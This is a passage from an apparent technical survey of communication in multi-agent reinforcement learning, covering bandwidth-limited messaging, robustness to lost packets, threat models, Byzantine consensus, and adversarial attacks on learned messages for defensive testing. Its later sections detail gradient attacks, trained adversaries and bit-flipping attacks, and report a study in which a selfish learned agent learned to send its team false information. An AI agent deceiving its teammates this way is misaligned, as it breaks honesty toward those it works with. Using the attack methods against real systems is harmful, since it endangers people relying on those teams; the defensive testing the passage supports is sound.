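1. A noiseless channel with a frequency range of $B$ hertz and $K$ distinguishable signal levels carries at most $2B\log_2 K$ bits per second. If the team sends $n$ messages a second, each message can have at most $2B\log_2 K / n$ bits.
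2. Entropy measures how unpredictable a message is, and no lossless code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy of the rounded message.
3. Rounding $d$ continuous numbers to steps of size $\Delta$ changes their entropy by $d\log_2\Delta$.

Together these give the bound

$$H(m) \le \frac{2B\log_2 K}{n} + d\log_2\Delta$$

For example, a channel of 3,200 hertz with four signal levels carries 12,800 bits per second. At 100 messages per second, each message can use 128 bits, exactly the size of the 2-bit design's messages in the first table. Noise, headers and gaps between transmissions reduce the number of bits available.

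IMAC applies the limit through the information bottleneck, a principle that rewards a message for being useful and charges it for every bit it reveals about its source. Each agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[Q] - \lambda\, I(X_i; M_i)$$

where $Q$ is the expected future reward, $X_i$ is everything the agent observes and receives, and $I(X_i; M_i)$ is the mutual information between that input and the message. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly training compresses. (Wang and colleagues call it $\beta$, but it has nothing to do with the budget of Canesse and colleagues.) The mutual information is hard to compute, so training uses an upper limit on it, the average distance between the distribution of messages for a given input and a fixed bell curve $z(m)$:

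$$I(X_i; M_i) \le \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(m_i \mid x_i)\,\|\,z(m_i)\big)\big]$$

A narrower bell curve forces messages to have lower entropy. In a navigation task, a variance of 1 worked best. Narrower curves removed useful information, and wider ones slowed learning.

The weak point is that Wang and colleagues simulate a limited link at run time by reducing the variance of the messages, without counting bits. Halving the spread of every number lowers the entropy by one bit per number. But the sender transmits fewer bits only if it keeps the same rounding step and uses a code that takes advantage of the narrower range, so sending every value as a 32-bit number saves no bandwidth.

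The results are also less uniform than the paper's text suggests. Wang and colleagues tested each method's predators against each method's prey in a pursuit game, and they write that IMAC's predators beat all the others against the same prey. Their table supports this for four of the five groups of prey. Against prey trained with SchedNet, a method that limits the number of senders, TarMAC's predators outscored IMAC's by 32.52 to 22.67.

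Tightening the limit after training also gave mixed results, so training for one limit does not reliably prepare a team for a tighter one. Against IMAC's ordinary prey, IMAC predators trained for a variance of 5 and restricted to 1 at run time scored 9.97, while predators from a method trained without any limit scored 22.38 under the same restriction. Against other prey, IMAC scored higher, with 38.86 compared with 18.01 for the other method.

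### Fewer senders: schedulers

Agents that share a frequency have to take turns sending. In SchedNet, which Kim, Moon and colleagues proposed in 2019, each agent rates the importance of its current observation, and a scheduler uses these ratings to choose the subset of agents that can send at each step.

A scheduler can reduce the bandwidth used by headers as well as content, since an agent without a slot sends no message packet. But the other agents then act on older information. If ten cars take equal turns in two slots, each car sends once every five steps, and its latest message is on average two steps old. A learned scheduler can give more slots to the cars near the junction, but the other cars then wait even longer to send.

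SchedNet also offers an agent only two choices, a full message or nothing. Sun, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Size Message Scheduling for Multi-Agent Communication under Limited Bandwidth*, divide the budget more finely. Every agent sends the scheduler a number that expresses how useful its message would be. The scheduler turns these into weights $w_i$ that sum to one, and from a total budget of $B$ numbers gives agent $i$

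$$b_i = 2\left\lceil \left(\tfrac{B}{2} - n\right) w_i \right\rceil$$

With $B = 64$, four agents and weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first agent may send 40 numbers and the others 6 each. The total of 58 stays within the budget even after rounding up.

To fit a message of 32 numbers into its share of the bandwidth, the agent applies a Fourier transform, which rewrites the message as a sum of waves of different frequencies. It sends only the lowest frequencies, and the receiver rebuilds an approximate message from them. In sound recordings, most of the content is often in the low frequencies because neighbouring samples are similar. The numbers in a learned message have no natural order, so the method depends on training the agents with the high frequencies removed, so that they can learn to put important content in the low ones. One message from a trained team had almost no content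 above the ninth frequency.

Sun and colleagues compared the methods at the same budget of 64 numbers, enough for two full messages per step under SchedNet. In a pursuit task, four predators using their method caught the prey 11.42 times per episode, compared with 0.97 times under SchedNet and 1.97 under a third method, in which agents share a memory. The other two methods ended training with negative rewards, so they had barely learned the task, and the gap may be due as much to difficult training as to better use of the link. Tests of Sun and colleagues' method at different budgets don't depend on how well the other methods trained. With 24 numbers for the whole team instead of 128, it still came close to the result with full messages.

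The budget of 64 does not cover the scheduling. At every step, each agent has to report its rating to the central scheduler and receive an allocation before it can send. On a link with 28-byte headers, the report and allocation could easily use more bandwidth than the message.

Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, compress messages with the discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform, but don't use a scheduler. Their method, MARC, also adds a second training goal, intended to make messages informative. A separate network predicts each agent's next observation from its previous observations and messages, and the prediction error is added to the loss. In one StarCraft task, the added goal narrowed the range of message values from about ±10 to about ±4. Pina and colleagues support the goal with a proof that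 knowing past messages cannot increase the uncertainty about an observation. The proof holds for any message, even random noise, so the evidence for the added goal has to come from the experiments.

Without compression, MARC learned faster or reached higher scores than CommNet and TarMAC in most of the tasks. Compression shortened its messages from ten numbers to between two and eight. Performance declined as messages got shorter, but in one of the two tasks tested with VDN, a simple base method, the team with compressed messages still did much better than the one without messages. Pina and colleagues compressed only MARC's messages, so these tests do not show whether MARC would beat another method at the same budget. Their "lossy channel" removes part of every message rather than dropping whole packets.

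MARC's agents may also send more than the ten numbers in each message. As the equations are written, each agent's message is a weighted sum of values computed from every agent's history. The agents would have to exchange these values, uncompressed and 64 numbers each, before any of them could form its message. A bandwidth count should include every value that passes from one agent to another, whether or not it is called a message.

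A team can reduce the number of senders and shrink the messages at the same time. *CGIBNet* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) treats the team as a graph with a link from every agent to every other, then adds one penalty that removes links and another that compresses the messages sent over the remaining ones. The paper points out that IMAC gives messages different weights but keeps every link. A message with a weight near zero still uses the channel, even though the receiver ignores it.

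### Fewer moments: gates and message control

With gates, each agent decides for itself whether to send a message, so the team needs no central scheduler, and an unsent message saves the header as well as the content. But gates often stay open. Canesse and colleagues found that IC3Net's gate was open almost all the time on their cooperative tasks, so IC3Net used as much of the link as a method without a gate. When a team shares its reward, an extra message usually doesn't lower that reward, so training doesn't discourage it. Tian and colleagues likewise criticise IC3Net and another gated method, G2A, for not penalising how often agents send.

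Farooq and Iqbal combine their codebook with a gate and show the effect of not penalizing messages. They tried two penalties, one that subtracts 0.1 from the reward for each message sent and one that adds the gate's probability of sending to the training loss.

| Penalty during training | Success | Bits per episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 2,891 |
| Cost per message only | 37.1% | 1,245 |
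| Penalty on the gate only | 36.8% | 1,090 |
| Both | 38.8% | 800 |

Without a penalty, the gated team sent slightly more than the team that shared full observations. With both penalties, traffic fell by 72% and success did not fall. But when a stricter gate reduced traffic to 450 bits, success fell to 32.1%, and at 200 bits it was 18.9%, not far above the 13.8% for a team that sent no messages.

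A penalty controls the average load, but a radio has a limit at every moment. Farooq and Iqbal report 0.1 messages per step while agents move around routinely and 15.2 messages in three steps when they discover a target. Four agents that send at most once per step could produce only 12, so the exact figure is doubtful. If the designer sizes the link for the average, packets will collide or queue when the team most needs them. The average can also exceed the budget. The team overshot by 8% on average with a simple penalty and by less than 2% with a penalty that rises automatically while the team is over budget.

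Other methods use a measurement to decide whether to send a message. Gated-ACML (2020) compares the expected reward with and without the message and sends it if the difference passes a threshold. Variance-based control (2019) penalises variation in messages during training, so that those that change little can be left out. Temporal message control (2020) exploits the frequent similarity between successive messages. The sender sends nothing while its message has hardly changed, and the receiver reuses the last one from a buffer. Wang and colleagues object that thresholds set by hand are hard to choose in complex tasks.

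A buffer also creates a problem. A receiver that gets no message assumes that nothing has changed, but the packet may have been lost. At the junction, if a car's "I have started moving" message is lost, the other cars still have it recorded as stationary. The designer can limit the damage by making agents send at regular intervals, even when nothing has changed, and by timestamping each message so that the receiver knows how old it is. SLIM's message store records these timestamps. The store did not help in predator-prey at the lowest budgets, perhaps because one or two numbers cannot express both a place and its significance.

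### Training for links that lose messages

Compression can make lost packets more harmful, because each remaining message contains more of what the receiver needs. The usual protection is to drop some messages deliberately during training. In message dropout, a 2019 technique, the simulator deletes each message with a fixed probability, so the policy learns to act sensibly without it.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) builds on this. A model of the link marks each message as intact or lost. The training reward then gets a bonus when an agent's actions depend on intact messages and a deduction when they depend on lost ones. In Simple_Tag, a pursuit task, the paper tests teams on a link that fails according to the distance between agents. The figures are average rewards per episode:

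| Training | Perfect link | Light loss | Medium loss | Heavy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a perfect link | 75.9 | 19.5 | 10.9 | 1.5 |
| With 20% of messages dropped | 70.3 | 69.0 | 70.1 | 68.7 |
| With 20% dropped and the adjusted reward | 134.7 | 136.9 | 135.3 | 138.0 |
| Without messages | 5.2 | 23.5 | 44.8 | 71.2 |

Dropping a fifth of the messages in training lowered this team's score by about 6 points on a perfect link but prevented a collapse on a bad one. The adjusted reward nearly doubled the score even on a perfect link, so much of its benefit is unrelated to robustness. The results vary very widely (the result of 138.0 has a standard deviation of 88.1).

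The last row is a reason for caution, because the score of a team that sends no messages rises from 5.2 to 71.2 as the link gets worse, even though link quality should not affect it. Something other than the channel must differ between these tests, so the row cannot serve as a baseline. If the 71.2 is right, the team with ordinary dropout did no better under heavy loss than a team without a channel.

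A 20% dropout rate does not suit every link. Under heavy loss in Simple_Adversary, another of the paper's tasks, the team trained with 20% dropout scored −27.3, while a team trained with 80% dropout scored −6.8, slightly better than the −8.8 of the paper's own method. But in the Simple_Reference task, training with 80% dropout lowered the score on a perfect link from 54.4 to 38.0, because agents that rarely receive messages have little chance to learn what the messages mean.

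The best results came from training on the loss pattern the team would later face. With medium loss, this raised the score of the paper's method from 73.8 to 107.5 in Simple_Reference and from −127.6 to −98.0 in Simple_Spread, where agents cover several landmarks. A designer who can measure the real link should therefore record which packets arrive and how late, and replay those records in the simulator together with the rounding and the size limit. Training should cover the link's delays as well as its losses. Farooq and Iqbal's agents kept 85 to 92% of their performance with delays of 50 to 200 milliseconds and 85% when a fifth of the packets were lost, but the delay on a kilometre-long underwater link is more than three times the longest they faced.

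## Stating who can tamper with messages

An attacker can destroy the most important messages or change them so that the receiver acts wrongly, whereas accidental packet loss affects messages regardless of their content. A team may withstand one attacker and fail against another, so a test of robustness needs a threat model, a written list of assumptions about the attacker. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts these assumptions into knowledge, capability and objective, for an attacker who corrupts sensor readings. Attacks on messages need a more detailed list, because a message can go wrong at the sender, on the link or at a single receiver.

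### What to specify

A threat model first states the attacker's position. An attacker on the link can tamper with messages after a genuine agent has sent them, while an attacker inside a team member decides what that member sends. Controlling a member often gives the attacker more than control of its messages. In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) study drones and self-driving cars that share what they see, and assume that all agents run the same neural network. In such a team, anyone who extracts one vehicle's software has the weights of all of them.

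Next comes what the attacker can do to a message. The mildest option is to alter it slightly, adding a change $\delta$ of limited size:

$$m' = m + \delta, \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \epsilon$$

The subscript $p$ denotes how the change is measured, which varies between papers. Tu and colleagues limit the largest change to any single number. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, limit the straight-line distance between the original and altered messages. If each of 64 numbers can change by 0.1, that distance can reach 0.8, eight times what a straight-line limit of 0.1 allows.

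Limiting the size of the numerical change an attacker can make to a message rules out many plausible attacks. Sun, Zheng and colleagues point out in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) that swapping one word in a sentence, or shifting a signal by a few bits, produces a large numerical change in a message that still looks normal. They therefore let the attacker replace messages entirely. An attacker can also inject a message that no agent sent. Standen and colleagues, following their 2023 survey, *SoK*, treat this as a separate kind of attack. An attacker can also block a genuine message, or delay it until it is out of date, without changing its content.

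The number of corrupted senders can have a fixed maximum or depend on chance, and the two are easy to confuse. In *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023), the attacker changes each message with probability $p$. With $p = 0.2$ in a team of ten, the attacker changes an average of 1.8 of the nine messages that reach an agent in each step, but five or more are false in about 2% of steps. Over a 40-step episode, a given agent has about a 55% chance of receiving mostly false messages in at least one step. A defence designed for a corrupted minority will therefore sometimes fail this test even when it works as intended.

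In a large fleet, where members hear only their neighbours, a limit on the number of corrupt members in the whole team may be unrealistic. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) also considers a local limit, which allows any number of corrupt members as long as no honest member has more than a set number of them as neighbours.

The threat model should also specify who receives the false message. Some attacks change the message to one victim, while others change a broadcast that reaches everyone. A compromised agent on a shared radio channel normally sends everyone the same false message, but if it sends a separate copy to each receiver, it can make each copy different. LeBlanc and colleagues call an agent malicious if it sends everyone the same false message and Byzantine if it can send different messages to different receivers.

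An attacker's knowledge is usually described as white-box or black-box, but these labels are too vague for a test. For Tu and colleagues, a white-box attacker has the victim's weights. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes its white-box attacker as knowing the global state and the victims' algorithms. Black-box attackers may also know quite a lot. According to *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), even the most restricted earlier ones, apart from those that add noise, needed pairs of observations and actions. An attacker without the weights can train a substitute network, but that network's messages will probably use a different code from the victim's, so Tu and colleagues let the attacker record real messages from the channel. A threat model should state separately whether the attacker has access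 to the weights, the true state, recorded messages and the design of any defence.

The attacker may also need to stay hidden. Standen and colleagues relate the risk of detection to the size of the change, the number of changed messages and how often the attack occurs. Xue and colleagues make their compromised agents act normally and forbid them to cooperate with each other. Forbidding cooperation favours the defender, since attackers who plan their messages together can do more damage. A limit on the size of the change only approximates the risk of detection. Nobody reads learned messages by eye, so if the team has an automatic check for unusual messages, the test should require the attacker to pass it.

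### What encryption and authentication stop

Encryption stops an outsider from reading messages, but not always from changing them. A stream cipher combines each bit of a message with a secret bit, so an outsider who flips a bit in the encrypted message also flips it in the decrypted one. In a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$, and the outsider can do this without knowing the original value.

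Authentication lets the receiver detect messages that an outsider has forged or altered. The sender attaches a code computed from the message and a secret key, and the receiver rejects any message whose code does not match. An outsider could still record a valid message and send it again. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) recommend preventing this with sequence numbers, so that no two signed messages are the same. With sequence numbers alone, an outsider could still record a message, block it and deliver the recording two seconds later, and the receiver would accept it because the number is new. To detect the delay, the receiver also needs a timestamp and a clock that roughly agrees with the sender's.

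The choice of keys affects how many senders an attacker can impersonate after one break-in. If all ten drones in a team share one key, an attacker who captures one drone can send valid messages as any of the others. With digital signatures, each drone has its own private key, so the attacker can sign only as the captured drone. But Ed25519, a common signature scheme, adds 64 bytes to each message. For the ten-agent team that sends 64 two-bit numbers, this raises the load from 35.2 to 86.4 kbit/s, more than LoRaWAN can carry.

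A valid signature proves who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the content is true. Sun, Zheng and colleagues note that an attacker who has hacked an agent can change its messages before they leave, and encryption does not prevent this. The attacker may not even need to compromise the agent's software. If someone feeds a drone a false satellite position, a drone working normally will encode it, sign it and send it to the rest of the team.

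### Jamming as a bandwidth cut

A jammer transmits noise on the team's frequency so that receivers cannot decode the messages. It needs no keys and no knowledge of the agents' networks. Jamming reduces the team's bandwidth budget, and the attacker decides when and by how much.

The timing of an attack makes a large difference. Suppose a jammer blocks four of the 40 steps in a junction episode, or 10% of the messages. If the same share of messages were lost independently at random, a car in a group of ten would miss all nine incoming messages in only one step in a billion. The jammer can block all nine for four consecutive steps, just as two cars approach the crossing. A team trained with 10% random dropout has almost no experience of this. Encryption doesn't hide when messages are sent, so a jammer can still wait for a burst of traffic and block it.

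A threat model for jamming should state what share of the time the jammer can transmit, how long it can transmit without a break, which receivers are in range, and whether it reacts to traffic. The tester can then delete messages within those limits, first at random steps and then at the steps where losing them does the most harm.

Receivers may mistake a jammed message for deliberate silence, just as they may with a lost packet. Lamport and colleagues detect missing messages by using a deadline, which requires a known maximum delay for sending a message and clocks that differ by no more than a known amount.

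### Agreement when some members lie

Research on distributed computing has established how many dishonest members a group can tolerate under certain conditions. Lamport and colleagues describe a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one the commander sent.

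Three participants cannot do this if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the first lieutenant receives "attack" from the commander, while the second reports that the commander said "retreat". The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the second is lying or the commander gave two different orders. In general, a group with $f$ traitors needs more than $3f$ members, so a team of ten can tolerate three traitors. The requirement is the same even if members only need to agree approximately, for example on a time of attack to within ten minutes.

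This bound applies to unsigned messages. The matching method assumes that messages arrive unchanged and that receivers know who sent them and can detect a missing one. With signatures that nobody can forge, the loyal members can agree despite any number of traitors. If a commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants can detect the lie by comparing them.

Signatures also change the effect of jamming. When messages are unsigned, a broken link looks the same as a faulty member, so the limit of $f$ has to cover both. If the messages are signed, a broken link removes only one connection, and agreement remains possible as long as the loyal members can still reach one another through loyal members.

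Both methods can require many messages. Distributing one value among $n$ members can take up to $(n-1)(n-2)\cdots(n-f-1)$ messages, or 3,024 for ten members and three traitors. If all ten distribute a value, the total can reach 30,240, compared with 90 when each sends a copy to the other nine. Combining messages can reduce the number, but the method still needs $f+1$ consecutive rounds.

### Resilient consensus

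LeBlanc and colleagues study a cheaper method for members that each hold a number and want to settle on a common one. In ordinary averaging, every member repeatedly moves towards the average of its neighbours' values, and a single member that never changes its own value can pull the whole group to it. In their method, W-MSR, each member does the following at every step:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
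2. It discards the $f$ largest values, or all values above its own if there are fewer than $f$ of those. It does the same at the bottom of the list.
3. It takes a weighted average of the remaining values and its own.

The method works only if the network is well enough connected, but the usual measure of connectivity, the number of members that must be removed to split the network, is the wrong way to judge this. In one example, eight members form two groups of four. Each member is linked to everyone in its own group and to two members of the other, so splitting the network requires removing five members. With $f = 2$ and a different starting value in each group, each member discards both values it receives from the other group, so the groups never agree even though no member is lying.

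LeBlanc and colleagues prove a condition for $f$ malicious members that must hold for every pair of non-overlapping groups in the network. Either every member of one group has at least $f+1$ neighbours outside that group, or at least $f+1$ members across the two groups have that many neighbours outside their own group. They knew of no efficient way to check this in a large network. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) later checked the result by computer and found imprecise quantifiers in the main theorem and several gaps in the proof. *Event-triggered Approximate Byzantine Consensus* relaxes the condition on the network by relaying values over several links.

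For ten members who all hear each other, the theorems allow four malicious members but only three Byzantine ones, because Byzantine members can tell different receivers different things. The limit of three matches the bound of Lamport and colleagues.

The method can still work under temporary jamming. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated 14 members, one of them malicious, and removed about half the links in nine of every ten steps. The honest members still converged, but more slowly, and the delay may be too long for cars at a junction.

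The guarantee is also limited to keeping the final value between the honest members' lowest and highest starting values. The attacker can still choose where in that range it falls.

### Why the limits do not carry over to learned messages

These methods suit a group that should agree on one value, but messages in a learned team are supposed to differ. At the junction, each car is in a different place, and the most unusual message may come from the only car near a hazard. A receiver that discards extreme values could therefore discard the only warning about that hazard.

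Learned messages also have no correct value that receivers could agree on. Tu and colleagues point out that two networks trained for the same task can encode the same information with the numbers in a different order. Staying between honest values is less reassuring for learned vectors than for temperature readings, because a point between two honest messages may decode as a situation that no car reported.

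Agreement protocols can still protect any part of a message that has a defined meaning, such as which car crosses first. They also help when several agents measure the same thing. Lamport and colleagues point out that agreement only ensures that everyone uses the same input, which can still be meaningless if it comes from a faulty sensor.

### Two threat models

The following examples fill in each item for two invented teams. Both teams sign and timestamp their messages, and the drones also encrypt theirs.

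| Item | Ten drones, outsider on the link | Eight cars, one compromised member |
|---|---|---|
| Position | A transmitter on the ground, without keys | The software of one car, with its signing key |
| Actions | Block messages, or delay them until the timestamp expires | Replace the car's own messages or withhold them |
| Corrupted senders | None, but jamming can silence all ten | One |
| Receivers | Every drone in range | All seven other cars, with the same message |
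| Knowledge | When each drone transmits, but not the content or the weights | The shared weights, the car's own observations, all messages it receives and the defence |
| Limits | Jams at most 10% of steps and at most ten in a row | Drives normally and passes the receivers' check for unusual messages |
| Objective | Fewer targets found | A collision |

The limits on jamming are placeholders, and a designer should replace them with figures for the actual mission and the equipment an opponent is likely to have. If the drones did not authenticate their messages, the outsider could also send false ones in any drone's name, and the number of corrupted senders would rise from zero to ten.

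The eight cars satisfy the $3f$ bound, since tolerating one traitor requires only four members. The compromised car also broadcasts, so the other seven receive the same message and have nothing to disagree about. It can still report an empty road where there is a car, so the test has to count collisions rather than check whether the cars agree.

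## Attacking one's own team in test

With a threat model written down, a tester can play the attacker and measure how far the team's performance falls. It makes sense to start with the easiest attack, random noise, which requires no knowledge of the team. A gradient attack uses the victim's weights to calculate a harmful change to each message. A learned adversary trains against the team over many episodes, so it can send a false message that does damage only several steps later. These last two tests are hardly necessary if the team already fails under noise, but it may withstand noise and still fail both.

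### Random noise

The result of a noise test depends on whether the noise replaces the messages or is added to them. When Lee and colleagues replaced every message at the junction with random numbers, success fell by about 60%. Tu and colleagues instead added a little uniform noise (up to 0.1) to the numbers agents sent each other, and it had no effect on performance.

Small random changes do little because they mostly cancel out. Suppose a message has $d$ numbers, the attacker may move each by up to $\epsilon$, and each affects the receiver's preference between two actions equally strongly, by an amount $g$ per unit. An attacker who moves every number in the right direction shifts the preference by $\epsilon g d$. Uniform noise shifts it by a typical amount (one standard deviation) of only

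$$\epsilon g \sqrt{d/3}$$

The deliberate attack is therefore $\sqrt{3d}$ times as strong, or about 14 times for a message of 64 numbers and 2.4 times for a message of two. A noise test becomes a worse guide to the effect of a deliberate attack as messages get longer.

Noise is still useful as a control for the stronger attacks. If noise of the same size does as much damage as a designed attack, the team is sensitive to any unfamiliar input, and the attack's design did not add to the damage.

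### Following the gradient

A gradient attack leaves the victim's weights alone and changes the message to increase a loss $L$, a number that the attacker defines so that it rises as the victim's decision gets worse. The standard method, projected gradient descent, repeats one update:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta + \eta\, \nabla_\delta L(m + \delta)\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the message $m$, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ shrinks the change to the permitted size if it is too large. Several small steps usually work better than one large one, because the gradient is accurate only close to the point where the attacker calculated it.

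Tu and colleagues applied this method in 2021 to self-driving vehicles that share what they perceive. Each vehicle encodes its laser scan as a grid of numbers and broadcasts the grid. The receiver combines the grids and draws a box around each object it detects. One malicious vehicle changes each number in its grid by at most 0.1. They measured detection by average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that counts a box as correct only if it closely matches a real object.

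| Vehicles in the scene | No attack | One attacker | Two attackers | Three attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.19 | 7.55 | | |
| 4 | 89.93 | 52.31 | 28.31 | 12.07 |
| 6 | 92.94 | 76.18 | 54.50 | 35.13 |

One attacker does less damage in a larger group because the receiver averages the grids, and each additional honest vehicle reduces the false grid's weight. The damage also varied between groups with the same proportion of attackers. With half the vehicles malicious, the score was 7.55 in a group of two and 35.13 in a group of six.

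The attackers in the table planned their changes together. When three attackers in a group of six instead acted independently, each assuming that all other messages were genuine, the score fell only to 51.58. A test with independent attackers can therefore seriously underestimate the damage a coordinated group can do.

A tester can also underestimate the danger by using a weak attack. With two vehicles, an attack that reversed the training loss lowered the detector's score to 20.8, while one that used a loss designed around how the detector selects its boxes lowered it to 7.55. The second attack had time for only one gradient step per laser scan, so it started each step from the change it had made to the previous scan. When Tu and colleagues made it start afresh for each scan, the score was 56.98. All three attacks had the same limit on the size of the change.

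An attack calculated on a substitute network barely worked, lowering the score from 82.19 to 81.31. Tu and colleagues then trained the substitute to encode its messages like recorded ones, until a second network had difficulty telling the two apart. This lowered the score to 72.45, compared with 7.55 for the attack that used the real weights. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also notes that attackers with less knowledge are typically less effective. A team that withstands a black-box attack may therefore still fail against an attacker who has its weights.

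These vehicles detected objects but did not drive. A missed object may or may not lead to a collision, so testing a team that acts requires running complete episodes.

### Training an adversary

A gradient attack normally tries to spoil one decision at a time. A learned adversary uses reinforcement learning to choose false messages that lower the team's reward over a whole episode. It can do this without access to the team's weights, but it needs many practice episodes or a large set of recordings.

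An adversary can learn to harm its team without being rewarded for harm. In an early example, *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained a cooperative team on a grid, then froze the team's networks and replaced one member with an agent that learned to maximise only its own reward. In two coverage tasks, six agents earned reward for visiting cells that no agent had visited before. In a path-planning task, 16 agents had to reach their own goals without entering a cell that another agent occupied. The table gives the average return of the cooperative members.

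| Task | Cooperative team, with messages | Cooperative team, without messages | One selfish member, unable to send | One selfish member, able to send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67.1 | 63.2 | 58.6 | 45.6 |
| Coverage of one half of a divided map | 52.9 | 38.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 |
| Path planning | 29.1 | 22.4 | 28.0 | 8.9 |

The selfish member learned to send false information about its observations, which more than doubled its own return in every task. Comparing the last two columns separates the harm done by its messages from the harm done by its movements. In path planning, the others lost about one point from its presence alone and another 19 from its messages.

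In all three tasks, the misled team also did worse than a team that never had a channel. Under the break-even formula for channels under attack, the first coverage task's channel is worth having only if a member that misleads the team is present in less than about 18% of episodes. The limits for the other two tasks are 77% and 33%. These figures are rough because the returns without messages have standard deviations of 5.9 to 11.0.

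When Blumenkamp and Prorok put the selfish agent in a separate area, where it did not compete with the others for cells, its messages did not affect performance. A tester who wants the worst case should therefore reward the adversary for the team's losses instead of its own gains. The cooperative members recovered most of their returns after further training alongside the selfish agent, but a deployed team that no longer trains would not recover this way.

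Xue and colleagues did reward the adversary for the team's losses. In their 2022 attack, a second network adds a change to each message that the compromised agent sends. The network's input is the agent's history, the messages it has received and the message it was about to send. Its reward is the negative of the team's reward, and training subtracts a penalty for moving away from the genuine message:

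$$0.001 \times (m - m')^2$$

A penalty like this discourages large changes without forbidding them. In an example that Xue and colleagues plotted, the attacked messages were quite different from the originals. Their results therefore do not apply to an attacker who must stay within a fixed distance of the original message or pass a check for unusual messages.

At the start of training, the adversary was in effect adding random noise, and the team's return did not visibly fall. By the end, it had reduced a CommNet team's return by 40% in one version of predator-prey and 33% in another. Xue and colleagues stopped training the adversary when the team's return reached a preset level, so longer training might have reduced the return further.

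TarMAC lost less at the traffic junction. On the easy level, success fell from 99.9% to 87.2%. On the hard level, it fell from 94.9% to 88.75%, but the 95% interval around the latter is ±7.29 points, so the attack may have had no effect there. The hard level has more cars, so its smaller loss would fit the averaging effect that Tu and colleagues found, but the intervals are too wide to be sure.

In 2023, Wu, Ye and colleagues trained an adversary without letting it interact with the team (*Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication*). The adversary sits between sender and receiver and flips bits in 16-bit messages.

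1. The attacker records the agents' observations, messages and actions.
2. It trains a substitute for each agent to imitate the recorded actions.
3. It has no access to the team's reward, so it rewards itself for situations and actions that the substitutes consider unlikely. The assumption is that a trained team usually does what earns reward.
4. It trains a network to select which bits to flip, with a penalty for each flipped bit.

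Wu and colleagues compared the adversary with random flipping of the same number of bits. In one simulated task, capture agents could not see their prey and depended on 48 bits from three teammates. The adversary flipped 7.5% of the bits, or between three and four. Each of these flips lowered the reward by 0.11, compared with 0.01 for a random flip. In another task, where the agents could sometimes see the prey, random flipping had almost no effect however many bits it changed, but the adversary still did damage.

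They repeated the comparison on small wheeled robots and reported that the adversary reduced reward by 201% on average relative to random flipping. This percentage is hard to interpret because the rewards are close to zero and can be negative. In the capture task, the average reward was −0.71 with the adversary and −0.18 with random flips. The results are averages over three episodes. They include no robot runs without interference, so the loss relative to normal performance can't be calculated. For one task, the printed average under attack also does not match the values for the individual robots.

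This is a black-box attack, but the adversary still needs every robot's observations while it runs. The adversary must also be able to alter messages in transit, which message authentication would prevent.

None of these experiments compares a gradient attack and a learned adversary on the same team under the same limits. A learned adversary has more freedom, but its training can fail and leave it weaker than a simple gradient attack. A tester should therefore run both and keep whichever result is worse for the team.

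### Choosing the message, the victim and the moment

Most earlier attacks chose arbitrarily which messages to alter. Standen and colleagues (2026) used gradients to choose the messages, the agent to mislead and the steps at which to attack. Their attacker knows the victim's weights and, at each attacked step, alters some of the messages that reach one agent. Each altered message must stay within a distance of 1 of the original. They tested the attack on a navigation task, two versions of predator-prey and two sizes of traffic junction.

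The agents estimate the future reward $Q(a)$ of each action $a$ and take the action with the highest estimate. Applying a softmax to the estimates turns them into probabilities $p(a)$. The usual untargeted loss lowers the probability of the action $a^*$ that the agent would have taken:

$$L_u = -\log p(a^*)$$

This loss is flawed because it treats all other actions as equally good for the attacker. Suppose that a predator assigns a value of 5.0 to moving north, 4.9 to moving east and −5.0 to staying put. Making it move east counts as a success, although this barely hurts the team.

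Standen and colleagues propose two alternatives. The maximum loss aims for the action with the lowest estimate, $a^-$:

$$L_m = \log p(a^-)$$

(This follows their description. The formula they print puts the largest gap between two estimates where the value of the worst action should be.) The worst action does the most damage if the agent takes it, but it may also be the hardest one to induce. The weighted loss is a compromise that weights each action by how much the agent would lose by taking it:

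$$L_w = \frac{\sum_a D(a)\,\log p(a)}{\sum_a D(a)}, \qquad D(a) = Q(a^*) - Q(a)$$

For the predator, the weights are about 1% for moving east and 99% for staying put.

The attacker makes all three choices with the same measurement. For the message from agent $j$ to agent $i$, it adds up the absolute gradients of the chosen loss with respect to every number in the message:

$$P(i,j) = \sum_k \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_{ij,k}} \right|$$

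A large value means that a small change to the message would raise the loss quickly. For each agent, the attacker selects a fixed number of messages with the highest values and sums those values. It attacks the agent with the largest total, but only if that total exceeds a threshold. It then calculates the change to the messages with 20 steps of projected gradient descent.

Standen and colleagues compared this method with six timing rules from earlier work. These rules use only the victim's estimates, such as the gap between those for the best and worst actions. The baseline attacks used the rules to choose the victim and when to attack, selected messages at random, and applied the untargeted loss.

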